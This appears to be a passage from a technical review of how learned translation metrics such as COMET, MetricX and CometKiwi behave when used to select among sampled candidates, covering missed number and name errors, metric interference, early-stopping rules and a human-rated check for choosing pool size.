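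### How little a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much each kind of error lowers the 2020 version's score. They took a correct translation, changed one thing in it, and scored both versions against the same 100 samples. The changes were adding, deleting or replacing one digit in a number, or replacing the whole number. They made equivalent changes to names and to ordinary nouns. They also repeated the test on beam search outputs, with two human translations as the references. The average losses were:

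| What they changed | Loss with samples as references | Loss with human translations as references |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| A name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| An ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

For comparison, replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 points for German–English and 1.56 for English–German. Damaging a noun lowered it about six times as much as damaging a number, though a wrong number can mislead a reader just as badly. Under BLEU, the average loss was larger for numbers (1.69 points) than for nouns (1.05). A translation may use a noun that few of the samples contain, so misspelling it lowers BLEU only slightly.

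In an earlier WMT test, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, which suggested that it handled numbers well. The two results are compatible because even a tiny penalty is enough to decide between translations that differ only in a number. Candidates in a pool differ in many ways at once, so a slightly better noun can outweigh the penalty for a wrong date.

In the normal model, the chance of selecting a translation with an error depends on how much the metric penalizes that error. Suppose that 10% of candidates have a wrong number, which lowers their scores by 0.04 on average, and that scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has a wrong number about 6% of the time. With a penalty of 0.23, as for a noun, that would fall to less than 0.5%. With the 0.04 penalty, increasing the pool to 1,000 candidates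 would only reduce the error rate from about 6% to 5%.

In this example the metric fails to screen out wrong numbers but does not favor them, so most of the pool's error rate carries over to the output. Amrhein and Sennrich do not report the error rate of a randomly chosen sample, which would show whether COMET did better or worse than chance.

### How far retraining helped

One remedy is to train the metric on examples of the error. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers or names to COMET's 640,000 training examples, and lowered the human ratings of the damaged translations by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty they tried, the average drop in score for a damaged number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the drop for a damaged noun. The retrained metric's rankings of translation systems matched human rankings about as well as before.

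The selected translations improved less than these figures suggest. F1 rose in all four columns of the first table, most for English–German names, but stayed below beam search in every column. The paper concludes that the retrained metric still cannot beat the lexical ones. That holds for English–German, but for German–English it beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names. Replacing a single digit still lowered the retrained metric's score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Adding more synthetic data did not help further. The paper suggests that the language model inside COMET may represent different numbers, and different rare names, very similarly, which may be hard to undo with later training.

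### Whether newer metrics still miss these errors

These versions of COMET are now several generations old. More recent studies still find that a good COMET score does not guarantee correct names or references to people and things:

- *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes an entry in a competition on translating names. Its three approaches had similar COMET scores, but Google's Gemini translated more of the names correctly.
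- *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests whether a text about one entity still seems to be about one entity after translation. Models with high scores on a reference-free version of COMET often failed, because their translations seemed to refer to two or more.

Both studies evaluated ordinary model output, so they show that the metric misses errors, but not what happens when it selects from a pool of candidates. Neither tested whether xCOMET or MetricX penalises a wrong digit enough, so it is unclear whether those metrics still have the weakness found in 2022, though there is good evidence that they miss other errors of meaning.

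### More accuracy errors, fewer errors of style

That evidence comes from the study by Kovacs and colleagues, who selected among translations generated by Gemini with epsilon sampling. In their automatic evaluation, MBR with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score. Their human evaluation covered 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. The Chinese–English and English–German texts came from WMT 2023, and the others from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set.

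Each cell below gives the MQM score for greedy decoding, then the score for MBR with MetricX (lower is better). "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

| Language pair | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.52 → 1.59 | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.30 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 → 3.15 | 1.72 → 2.57 | 0.42 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
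| English–German | 2.22 → 2.38 | 1.06 → 1.24 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 → 1.07 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.46 → 0.14 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 → 1.70 | 0.94 → 1.11 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 → 1.08 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.32 |

The difference between the totals, 1.52 and 1.59, is small and not statistically significant. But selection replaced some errors of style and terminology with errors of meaning, which are usually worse for the reader.

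Chinese–English is the only pair whose total changed significantly. Its accuracy errors rose by about half, while its fluency errors fell by a third. The paper also puts significance marks on the separate categories, but these match the marks on the totals, so they probably do not come from separate tests.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR prefers fluent but inaccurate translations. The Chinese–English ratings fit this description well. In the other five language pairs, fluency errors rose slightly, so the gain there was mostly in style and terminology.

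For the two WMT pairs, raters also judged selection with four other metrics:

| Selection | English–German total | Accuracy | Chinese–English total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 1.06 | 2.56 | 1.72 |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.38 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 1.42 | 3.05 | 2.54 |
| MBR with xCOMET | 2.74 | 1.62 | 3.04 | 2.44 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi | 2.96 | 1.53 | 2.98 | 2.25 |
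| MBR with COMET | 2.07 | 1.12 | 2.65 | 2.00 |

Accuracy was worse than with greedy decoding in all ten comparisons. The 2022 version of COMET did the least damage, and its total for English–German was slightly better than greedy decoding's. Averaging the ranks from many metrics avoided the problem, giving 0.70 accuracy error points over all six language pairs, compared with 0.80 for greedy decoding.

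In one of the Chinese–English examples, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers, literally, "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Greedy decoding kept this meaning. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet" but can ship that afternoon. The rater gave the stock claim 10 error points, but MetricX gave this translation an error score of 0.26 against the human reference, versus 0.66 for the greedy translation, and xCOMET gave it a perfect 1.000. CometKiwi and COMET scored it below the greedy translation.

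Kovacs and colleagues offer a possible reason for the increase in accuracy errors. MetricX scores a candidate only against the pseudo-references and doesn't use the source, so if many samples contain the same fluent mistake, a candidate with that mistake gets selected. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE and CometKiwi do use the source, and their selections also had more accuracy errors.

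### Why earlier studies found a gain

Earlier human evaluations, including those of MBR with BLEURT, found clear improvements. Kovacs and colleagues think the results differ most likely because their generator was stronger. In the older studies, professional human translations usually had far fewer errors than the machine output. In their study, greedy decoding had fewer error points than the human references, 1.52 compared with 1.80. They report that this held for every language pair, but in their table the Chinese–English references did slightly better than greedy decoding. They also acknowledge that the references may have been poor.

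They argue that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent and natural. Greedy output from Gemini had only 0.29 fluency error points, which left little room to improve fluency, while selecting by metric could still introduce errors of meaning. This is plausible, but the older totals do not show how much of the improvement came from fluency.

The baselines also differed. The BLEURT studies compared selection with beam search, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding and did not have beam search outputs rated. The effect of the different baseline is therefore unknown.

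The choice of metric could also matter, since raters in the newer study did not see translations selected by BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues compared each metric's scores with the human ratings they had and concluded that another metric would probably not have done much better. But BLEURT agreed with the raters better than MetricX did for English–German, one of the pairs where BLEURT had done well before. Their rank correlations with the ratings were 0.134 and 0.089 respectively when both used pseudo-references. All these correlations are low, and they come only from translations that some system had already selected, so they are weak evidence either way.

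The type of text seems to matter less. In Chinese–English, selecting translations with MetricX increased accuracy errors in news, user reviews and manuals. In English–German, the total was worse than with greedy decoding for news but slightly better for reviews, social media posts and speech.

Pool size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier studies used around 1,000 candidates and found gains, while this one used 128 and found none. But neither this study nor the one on numbers and names shows how errors change with pool size, because Kovacs and colleagues always used 128 candidates and Amrhein and Sennrich always used 100. An appendix to the newer study varies how many candidates one metric passes on to another, from 4 to 64, but the initial pool is always 128.

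### Why a held-out metric can hide the errors

A held-out metric can miss these errors because it often shares the weaknesses of the metric used for selection. In Chinese–English translation, selection with MetricX raised the xCOMET score from 90.9 to 93.9, even though raters found 23% more error points. COMET and BLEURT, however, each fell by 0.6 points.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls the general problem metric interference: a metric loses reliability as a judge once it, or a related metric, has influenced the output. Learned metrics often have similar designs and learn from similar human ratings, so their errors tend to coincide. If a held-out metric shares a fraction $b$ of the selection metric's error on average, then

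$$\text{held-out gain}=\text{quality gain}+b\times\text{winner's average error}$$

In the earlier example with 64 candidates, quality rose by 5.9 points and the winner's average error was 17.6. With $b=0.5$, the held-out metric would rise by 14.7 points, and more than half of that rise would come from error rather than better quality.

The paper tests this with a 7-billion-parameter Tower-V2 model and 20 epsilon samples per source. For English–Chinese, the average scores were:

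| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 1.40 | 43.2 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 1.30 | 39.8 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 1.29 | 38.9 |

After selection with COMET, scores improved on three of the four held-out learned metrics but fell on BLEURT and chrF. An evaluation with xCOMET alone would have shown a clear gain. In the other three language pairs, selecting with COMET raised BLEURT scores, and selecting with BLEURT raised COMET scores. The researchers repeated the analysis with 50 candidates and with a 70-billion-parameter model, and reached similar conclusions.

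The distortion is clearer in the scores for single segments. When the researchers compared greedy output from the larger and smaller models, COMET and chrF ranked the two translations in the same order in over 70% of segments. When they compared COMET-based MBR with greedy decoding, this fell to about 63%. In segments where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but by less. At WMT 2024, COMET scores for the Tower system's English–Chinese output were also inflated relative to human ratings.

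The problem also occurred with a large language model as the judge. In Chinese–English translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

Switching to another learned metric did not make the evaluation more reliable either. The researchers measured how well each metric matched the human ranking of Tower against the other WMT 2024 systems, where 1 means perfect agreement. COMET, which was used to select Tower's translations, scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822, xCOMET 0.820 and chrF 0.596. chrF is less likely to share COMET's errors, but it is too inaccurate to replace COMET.

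Their own correction predicts what COMET's score would have been without selection. It models how COMET relates to the other metrics on translations that no metric selected, then uses those metrics to estimate a COMET score for each selected translation. Overall, the corrected scores matched the human ranking no better, again at 0.828. The correction raised agreement slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685, when they compared Tower only with the strongest systems.

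## Choosing a pool size and knowing when to stop

Most of the experiments so far used one pool size, fixed in advance, for every sentence. Pool size affects both the amount of computation and the risk of metric exploitation, and most research on choosing it has tried to save computation.

### What a large pool costs

With 1,024 samples, MBR decoding takes about 1.05 million metric evaluations per sentence, while QE reranking takes 1,024. These counts are a poor guide to running time because COMET embeds each sentence once and can reuse the embedding in every comparison, so most of the million evaluations take little compute. When Chen and colleagues ran MBR with COMET on 512 candidates, the average segment took 54.9 seconds, with 53.5 spent generating the candidates and 1.4 scoring them.

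Scoring takes more compute than generation, however, when the metric has to process every pair of samples from scratch. In their experiments with MetricX, Trabelsi and colleagues used about 500 of Google's TPU chips for 5 hours per language pair to generate 1,024 samples per text. Scoring all the pairs took about 2,000 chips for 24 hours. That is about 2,500 chip-hours for generation and 48,000 for scoring, although the two steps used different versions of the chip.

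### Fewer comparisons, same pool

Several methods speed up MBR by skipping comparisons that are unlikely to matter. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, start with up to 256 candidates from beam search and 8 pseudo-references. They resample the pseudo-references 500 times with replacement and recompute each candidate's average score each time. They then remove any candidate that matches or beats the current best one in no more than 1% of the resamples. They repeat this with 16 pseudo-references, then 32, and so on up to 256, or until one candidate is left.

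For German to English with COMET, pruning reduced the average number of evaluations from 65,082 to 3,831 and left the COMET score unchanged at 78.37. In a human comparison, pruning gave the same translation as full MBR for 85% of sentences. For the rest, bilingual readers preferred full MBR in 48 cases and the pruned version in 42, with 35 ties. Total time for 100 sentences fell by only about half, from 398 to 211 seconds, because the system still had to generate and embed the sentences. Beam search took 27 seconds.

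Trabelsi and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations in a different way. Candidates that score well against one pseudo-reference tend to score well against the others, so their method computes a random fraction of the scores and estimates the rest. With 256 candidates and a sixteenth of the evaluations, the MetricX selection score for English–German fell from 77.15 to 76.95, while held-out COMET rose from 83.33 to 83.51. They suggest that the approximation acts as a kind of regularization. However, on the 65 segments that professional translators rated, its translations had more error points than those from full MBR (1.370 against 1.169).

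Both methods try to pick the same candidate as full MBR, so neither protects against a candidate that the metric overrates. Cheng and Vlachos warn that MBR and reranking may exploit noise in the metric, and they recommend adding human evaluation. The two methods also save little time when generation is the slow part. In the 512-candidate system of Chen and colleagues, they cut the total time per segment from 54.9 seconds to about 54.

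### Stopping when the score settles

Chen and colleagues reduce the pool itself. Their method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and records the best selection score after each step. After a window of $w$ steps, it compares the highest and lowest recorded scores. If they differ by at most 0.001, it stops and returns the current best candidate. Otherwise, it clears the record and starts a new window, generating at most 512 candidates in total.

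Here is an invented run for one sentence with $w=4$, so that each window covers 32 candidates:

| Candidates so far | Best QE score after each step | Range | Best MBR score after each step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 24, 32 | 0.812, 0.812, 0.826, 0.826 | 0.014 | 0.8690, 0.8570, 0.8610, 0.8560 | 0.0130 |
| 40, 48, 56, 64 | 0.826, 0.826, 0.826, 0.826 | 0 (stop) | 0.8540, 0.8555, 0.8535, 0.8540 | 0.0020 |
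| 72, 80, 88, 96 | – | – | 0.8533, 0.8537, 0.8531, 0.8534 | 0.0006 (stop) |

QE reranking stops at 64 candidates and MBR at 96. The QE score had already been flat for four steps by 48 candidates, but QUIT checks only at the end of a window.

In QE reranking, each candidate's score is fixed, so the best score rises only when a better candidate is added. In MBR, new candidates also serve as pseudo-references, so adding them changes every existing candidate's average, and the best score can fall. For example, a candidate that averages 0.88 over the first 8 pseudo-references and 0.84 over the next 8 drops to 0.86.

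Early MBR scores also tend to be too high, because QUIT compares each candidate with a set that includes the candidate itself. If a sentence scores 1 against itself and 0.85 against everything else, its average is 0.869 with 8 samples and 0.852 with 64.

The experiments covered 19 language pairs from the WMT 2024 and 2025 test sets and three models. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose language model, while TranslateGemma (12 billion parameters) and Hy-MT2 (30 billion) specialise in translation. Chen and colleagues used ancestral sampling at a temperature of 1.2. COMET made the selections for MBR and CometKiwi for QE reranking. Averaged over all the data, QUIT stopped at these pool sizes:

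| Window $w$ | QE reranking | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 133 |
| 8 | 129 | 252 |
| 16 | 273 | 389 |

With a window of 8, the whole process ran 3.43 to 4.12 times as fast for QE reranking and 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast for MBR, compared with the full pool of 512 candidates. Most held-out scores were statistically equivalent to those of the full pool.

### What the early stops reveal about exploitation

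Chen and colleagues present QUIT as a way to save time. But their tables also show what happens to held-out metrics as the pool grows, because a longer window means more candidates. These are some of the WMT 2024 results. GEMBA here is a language model, Gemma 4, prompted to mark errors much as MQM raters do, and scores nearer zero are better:

| System | Window | Selection score | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | GEMBA |
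|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, QE | 2 | 0.825 | 49.0 | 0.881 | 3.00 | −1.98 |
| Hy-MT2, QE | 4 | 0.829 | 48.8 | 0.881 | 2.98 | −2.03 |
| Hy-MT2, QE | 8 | 0.832 | 48.5 | 0.882 | 2.96 | −2.06 |
| Hy-MT2, QE | 16 | 0.834 | 48.2 | 0.882 | 2.96 | −2.16 |
| Hy-MT2, QE | all 512 | 0.837 | 47.7 | 0.880 | 2.98 | −2.37 |
| Hy-MT2, MBR | 2 | 0.871 | 49.8 | 0.885 | 2.96 | −1.82 |
| Hy-MT2, MBR | 8 | 0.873 | 49.9 | 0.887 | 2.93 | −1.79 |
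| Hy-MT2, MBR | all 512 | 0.873 | 49.9 | 0.887 | 2.92 | −1.79 |
| Qwen3, QE | 2 | 0.798 | 40.7 | 0.737 | 5.45 | −8.37 |
| Qwen3, QE | 8 | 0.813 | 40.5 | 0.752 | 5.13 | −7.92 |
| Qwen3, QE | 16 | 0.819 | 40.2 | 0.757 | 5.01 | −7.84 |
| Qwen3, QE | all 512 | 0.822 | 39.6 | 0.759 | 4.96 | −7.91 |

The results for Hy-MT2 with QE reranking look like metric exploitation. The selection score kept rising up to 512 candidates, while GEMBA's error penalty grew by about a fifth. All four held-out metrics were better with a window of 8 than with the full pool, although the differences in xCOMET and MetricX were tiny.

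The GEMBA losses also grew with pool size. The loss was 0.03 when the window went from 4 to 8, 0.10 from 8 to 16, and 0.21 from 16 to the full pool, with each step roughly doubling the number of candidates. This pattern fits the earlier model of rare overrated outputs. The high sampling temperature may have made such outputs more common than epsilon sampling would have.

MBR scores stayed nearly flat. MBR compares each candidate with the other samples, which probably kept out many of the odd candidates that CometKiwi overrated. The larger pools also supplied more pseudo-references.

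Qwen3, the weakest of the three models, had more to gain from a larger pool. Its GEMBA score improved up to a window of 16 and then worsened from −7.84 to −7.91, a difference small enough to be noise. Its chrF++ score fell throughout.

The held-out metrics sometimes disagree. On WMT 2025, going from a window of 4 to all 512 candidates raised Hy-MT2's xCOMET score from 0.615 to 0.622 but worsened its GEMBA score from −4.65 to −4.88. For TranslateGemma, the metrics split the same way on WMT 2024, but both improved with the full pool on WMT 2025. GEMBA deserves somewhat more weight here because xCOMET is related to CometKiwi, but GEMBA relies on a language-model judge, which makes its own mistakes. No humans rated these translations, so the evidence for exploitation comes from automatic metrics.

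### Why the selection score cannot show when to stop

QUIT stopped before much of the damage to Hy-MT2's translations occurred, but it did not detect the damage. With QE reranking, its stopping point is almost unrelated to translation quality.

Suppose that no two candidates tie and that any rise in the best score, however small, keeps generation going. QUIT then stops at the end of a window if no candidate after the window's first step has beaten the best so far. Independent samples are equally likely to arrive in any order, so for window number $b$ the probability of this is

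$$\frac{(b-1)w+1}{bw}$$

With $w=8$, that gives 1/8 for the first window, 9/16 for the second and 17/24 for the third. Adding up the possibilities gives an average of 154 candidates. Chen and colleagues also tested a tolerance of one millionth, which is close to this idealised rule, and measured an average of 144. For windows of 4 and 16, the formula predicts 68 and 322 candidates, and they measured 64 and 303. Repeated translations, which have tied scores, probably explain most of the gap between the predictions and the measurements.

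The formula does not depend on the metric, the model or the sentence, so QUIT would stop after about the same number of candidates if random numbers replaced CometKiwi's scores. The actual tolerance of 0.001 makes the stopping point depend slightly on the scores, but it lowers the average only from 144 to 133 candidates. For QE reranking, QUIT therefore works much like a smaller pool whose size varies at random.

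The MBR version carries more information because the range also reflects how stable the averages are. Chen and colleagues tested how well the range within a window ranked cases by the difference in quality between the current winner and the full pool's winner. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored an average of about 0.36 for MBR and 0.16 for QE reranking. But they measured the absolute difference, so stopping early with a better translation than the full pool's winner counts as an error, just as stopping with a worse one does.

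Other stopping rules have the same limitation. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each candidate as a box that costs $c$ to open and contains a reward, which is its selection score. If the distribution of rewards $v$ is known, the best policy is to stop at the first reward above a threshold $t$, where $t$ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,v-t)\bigr]=c$$

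At that threshold, the expected gain from one more box equals its cost. The distribution is unknown in practice, so their algorithm estimates the threshold as it samples. It matched the reward of ordinary best-of-$N$ with 15% to 35% fewer candidates.

*BEACON* (2025) also weighs the expected gain in score against the compute needed for more samples. It uses a statistical estimate of the score distribution and updates that estimate during generation. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether to draw a second. A slow first batch lowers the score at which their method stops.

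In all of these rules, only the cost of computing limits the search for higher scores. Jacobson and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the model's possible outputs, from 0 to 1. On that scale the equation becomes $(1-t)^2/2=c$. With a cost $c$ of 0.0002 per candidate, the threshold $t$ is 0.98, and it takes 50 candidates on average to find one above it. If computing becomes four times cheaper, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the average to 100. Cheaper computing therefore moves selection further into the highest scores, where a metric's worst errors may be.

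A badly overrated output also looks like a success. In the English–Icelandic example, the mostly Chinese output scored far above every earlier candidate. A threshold rule that had not already stopped would probably have accepted it at once. QUIT would have kept it too, because the best score would not have risen after that.

In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 questions and selected among them with a small reward model. As the pool grew, the selection score kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. They conclude that the best pool size cannot be determined from the score alone.

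### A check that uses quality

Choosing a pool size that avoids exploitation requires some evidence about quality from outside the selection metric. One practical procedure combines methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. Take a few hundred source segments typical of the intended use, and generate one large pool for each.
2. Draw nested subsets from each pool, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates, and select a winner from each, much as Tan and colleagues did with random subsets of 1,024.
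3. Plot the selection score against pool size, beside held-out metrics from other families. With CometKiwi as the selection metric, these might be chrF++ and a language-model judge. COMET and xCOMET are too closely related to it, because of the metric interference described in the previous section.
4. Have people rate the winners at three or four sizes around the point where the held-out metrics stop improving.
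5. Use the size at which the human ratings level off.

For QE reranking, the automatic curves don't even need random subsets. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a formula that averages over every possible subset at once. Sort a pool of $K$ candidates by selection score, with rank 1 the lowest. If no scores tie, the candidate at rank $j$ wins a random subset of size $n$ with probability

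$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ members must all come from below it. For example, suppose that four candidates, from lowest to highest selection score, have true qualities of 50, 70, 85 and 60. The average quality of the winner is then 66.25 for one candidate, 70 for two, 66.25 for three and 60 for four. Quality peaks at two candidates, although the selection score rises throughout.

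*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applies this kind of average to 8,192 responses per prompt. The average becomes less reliable near the full pool size, because only a few subsets exist and nearly all share the same winner. The pool should therefore be several times larger than any size being considered. Extrapolating beyond the pool with the normal model is risky, since the same paper finds that quality scores can depart from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes.

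MBR needs random subsets because each candidate's average score depends on which pseudo-references are present. But once the full table of pairwise scores exists, each subset can be scored by averaging the entries in its rows and columns, without new metric evaluations.

Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that when a language-model judge gives the same output a different score each time, reusing the scores that picked a winner can overstate the winner's expected score. Scoring the winner once more removes this bias, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

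### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a team runs the check on 400 segments, with greedy decoding as the baseline because that is what it would otherwise use:

| Output | Selection score | chrF++ | Language-model judge (nearer 0 is better) | Human rating, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.790 | 51.0 | −3.0 | 76.0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.795 | 50.9 | −2.9 | – |
| Best of 16 | 0.812 | 51.0 | −2.5 | 79.2 |
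| Best of 64 | 0.824 | 50.6 | −2.4 | 80.1 |
| Best of 256 | 0.833 | 49.8 | −2.7 | 78.0 |
| Best of 1,024 | 0.841 | 48.4 | −3.3 | – |

The selection score is highest with 1,024 candidates, but the judge's score starts to fall beyond 64 and chrF++ beyond 16. The team therefore pays for human ratings of greedy decoding and of pools of 16, 64 and 256 candidates.

The same people should rate every version of a segment without knowing the pool size, so that differences between raters and between easy and hard segments don't affect the comparison. If the difference between two versions of a segment has a standard deviation of 16 points, the average difference over 400 segments has a standard error of 0.8. The gain of 3.2 points from greedy decoding to 16 candidates is four standard errors and clearly real. The further gain of 0.9 points at 64 candidates could easily be noise, but the drop of 2.1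 points at 256 is probably real.

Sixteen candidates would be a sensible choice. Sixty-four might be slightly better, but generating them would take four times as much compute. Detecting a true difference of one point with 80% probability would take about 2,000 segments, so a small study can show where large gains end but not exactly where the peak is.

Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more formal rule, Safe Improvement. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each pool size's gain over the baseline, lowered further to account for testing several sizes at once, and picks the size with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single output without selection. In the example, the bounds are about 1.5 points for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 64 and 0.3 for 256, so the rule would pick 64. Unlike the choice of 16, this doesn't take into account the compute each pool size needs.

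In GSM8K tests with the strongest of the three language models and the weak reward model, always using 256 candidates often gave lower accuracy than generating a single answer. The Safe Improvement method selected a harmful pool size less often than picking the size with the highest estimated accuracy did.

### Reusing ratings of ordinary output

A team may already have human ratings of one randomly sampled output per prompt. It can then use the method of Schweisthal and colleagues, which needs only those ratings and additional unrated samples to show where each rated output ranks on the selection metric. The threshold calculation of Khalaf and colleagues needs a rating for every sampled candidate.

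Each rated output is then weighted by how likely it would be to win, using the earlier weight $Nu^{N-1}$ for score rank $u$. For a pool of 64, an output at the 99th percentile counts about 34 times and one at the 90th only 0.08 times, so a few high-scoring outputs dominate the estimate. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 ratings provide about as much information as 234 direct ratings of winners when the pool size is 8, but only 31 when it is 64.

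Schweisthal and colleagues reduce this noise by combining the ratings with a model's quality predictions, which they correct where the ratings disagree with them. Their method still loses precision for large pools. Old ratings can help rule out small pools that do little good, but finding out whether 256 candidates are worse than 64 will usually require new ratings of the winners.

The answer also applies only to the system tested. On the same WMT 2024 texts, with the same sampler and CometKiwi as the selection metric, GEMBA scores were highest with the smallest pools for Hy-MT2 and with pools of several hundred candidates for Qwen3. A team that changes its model, sampling settings or selection metric should therefore repeat the check.
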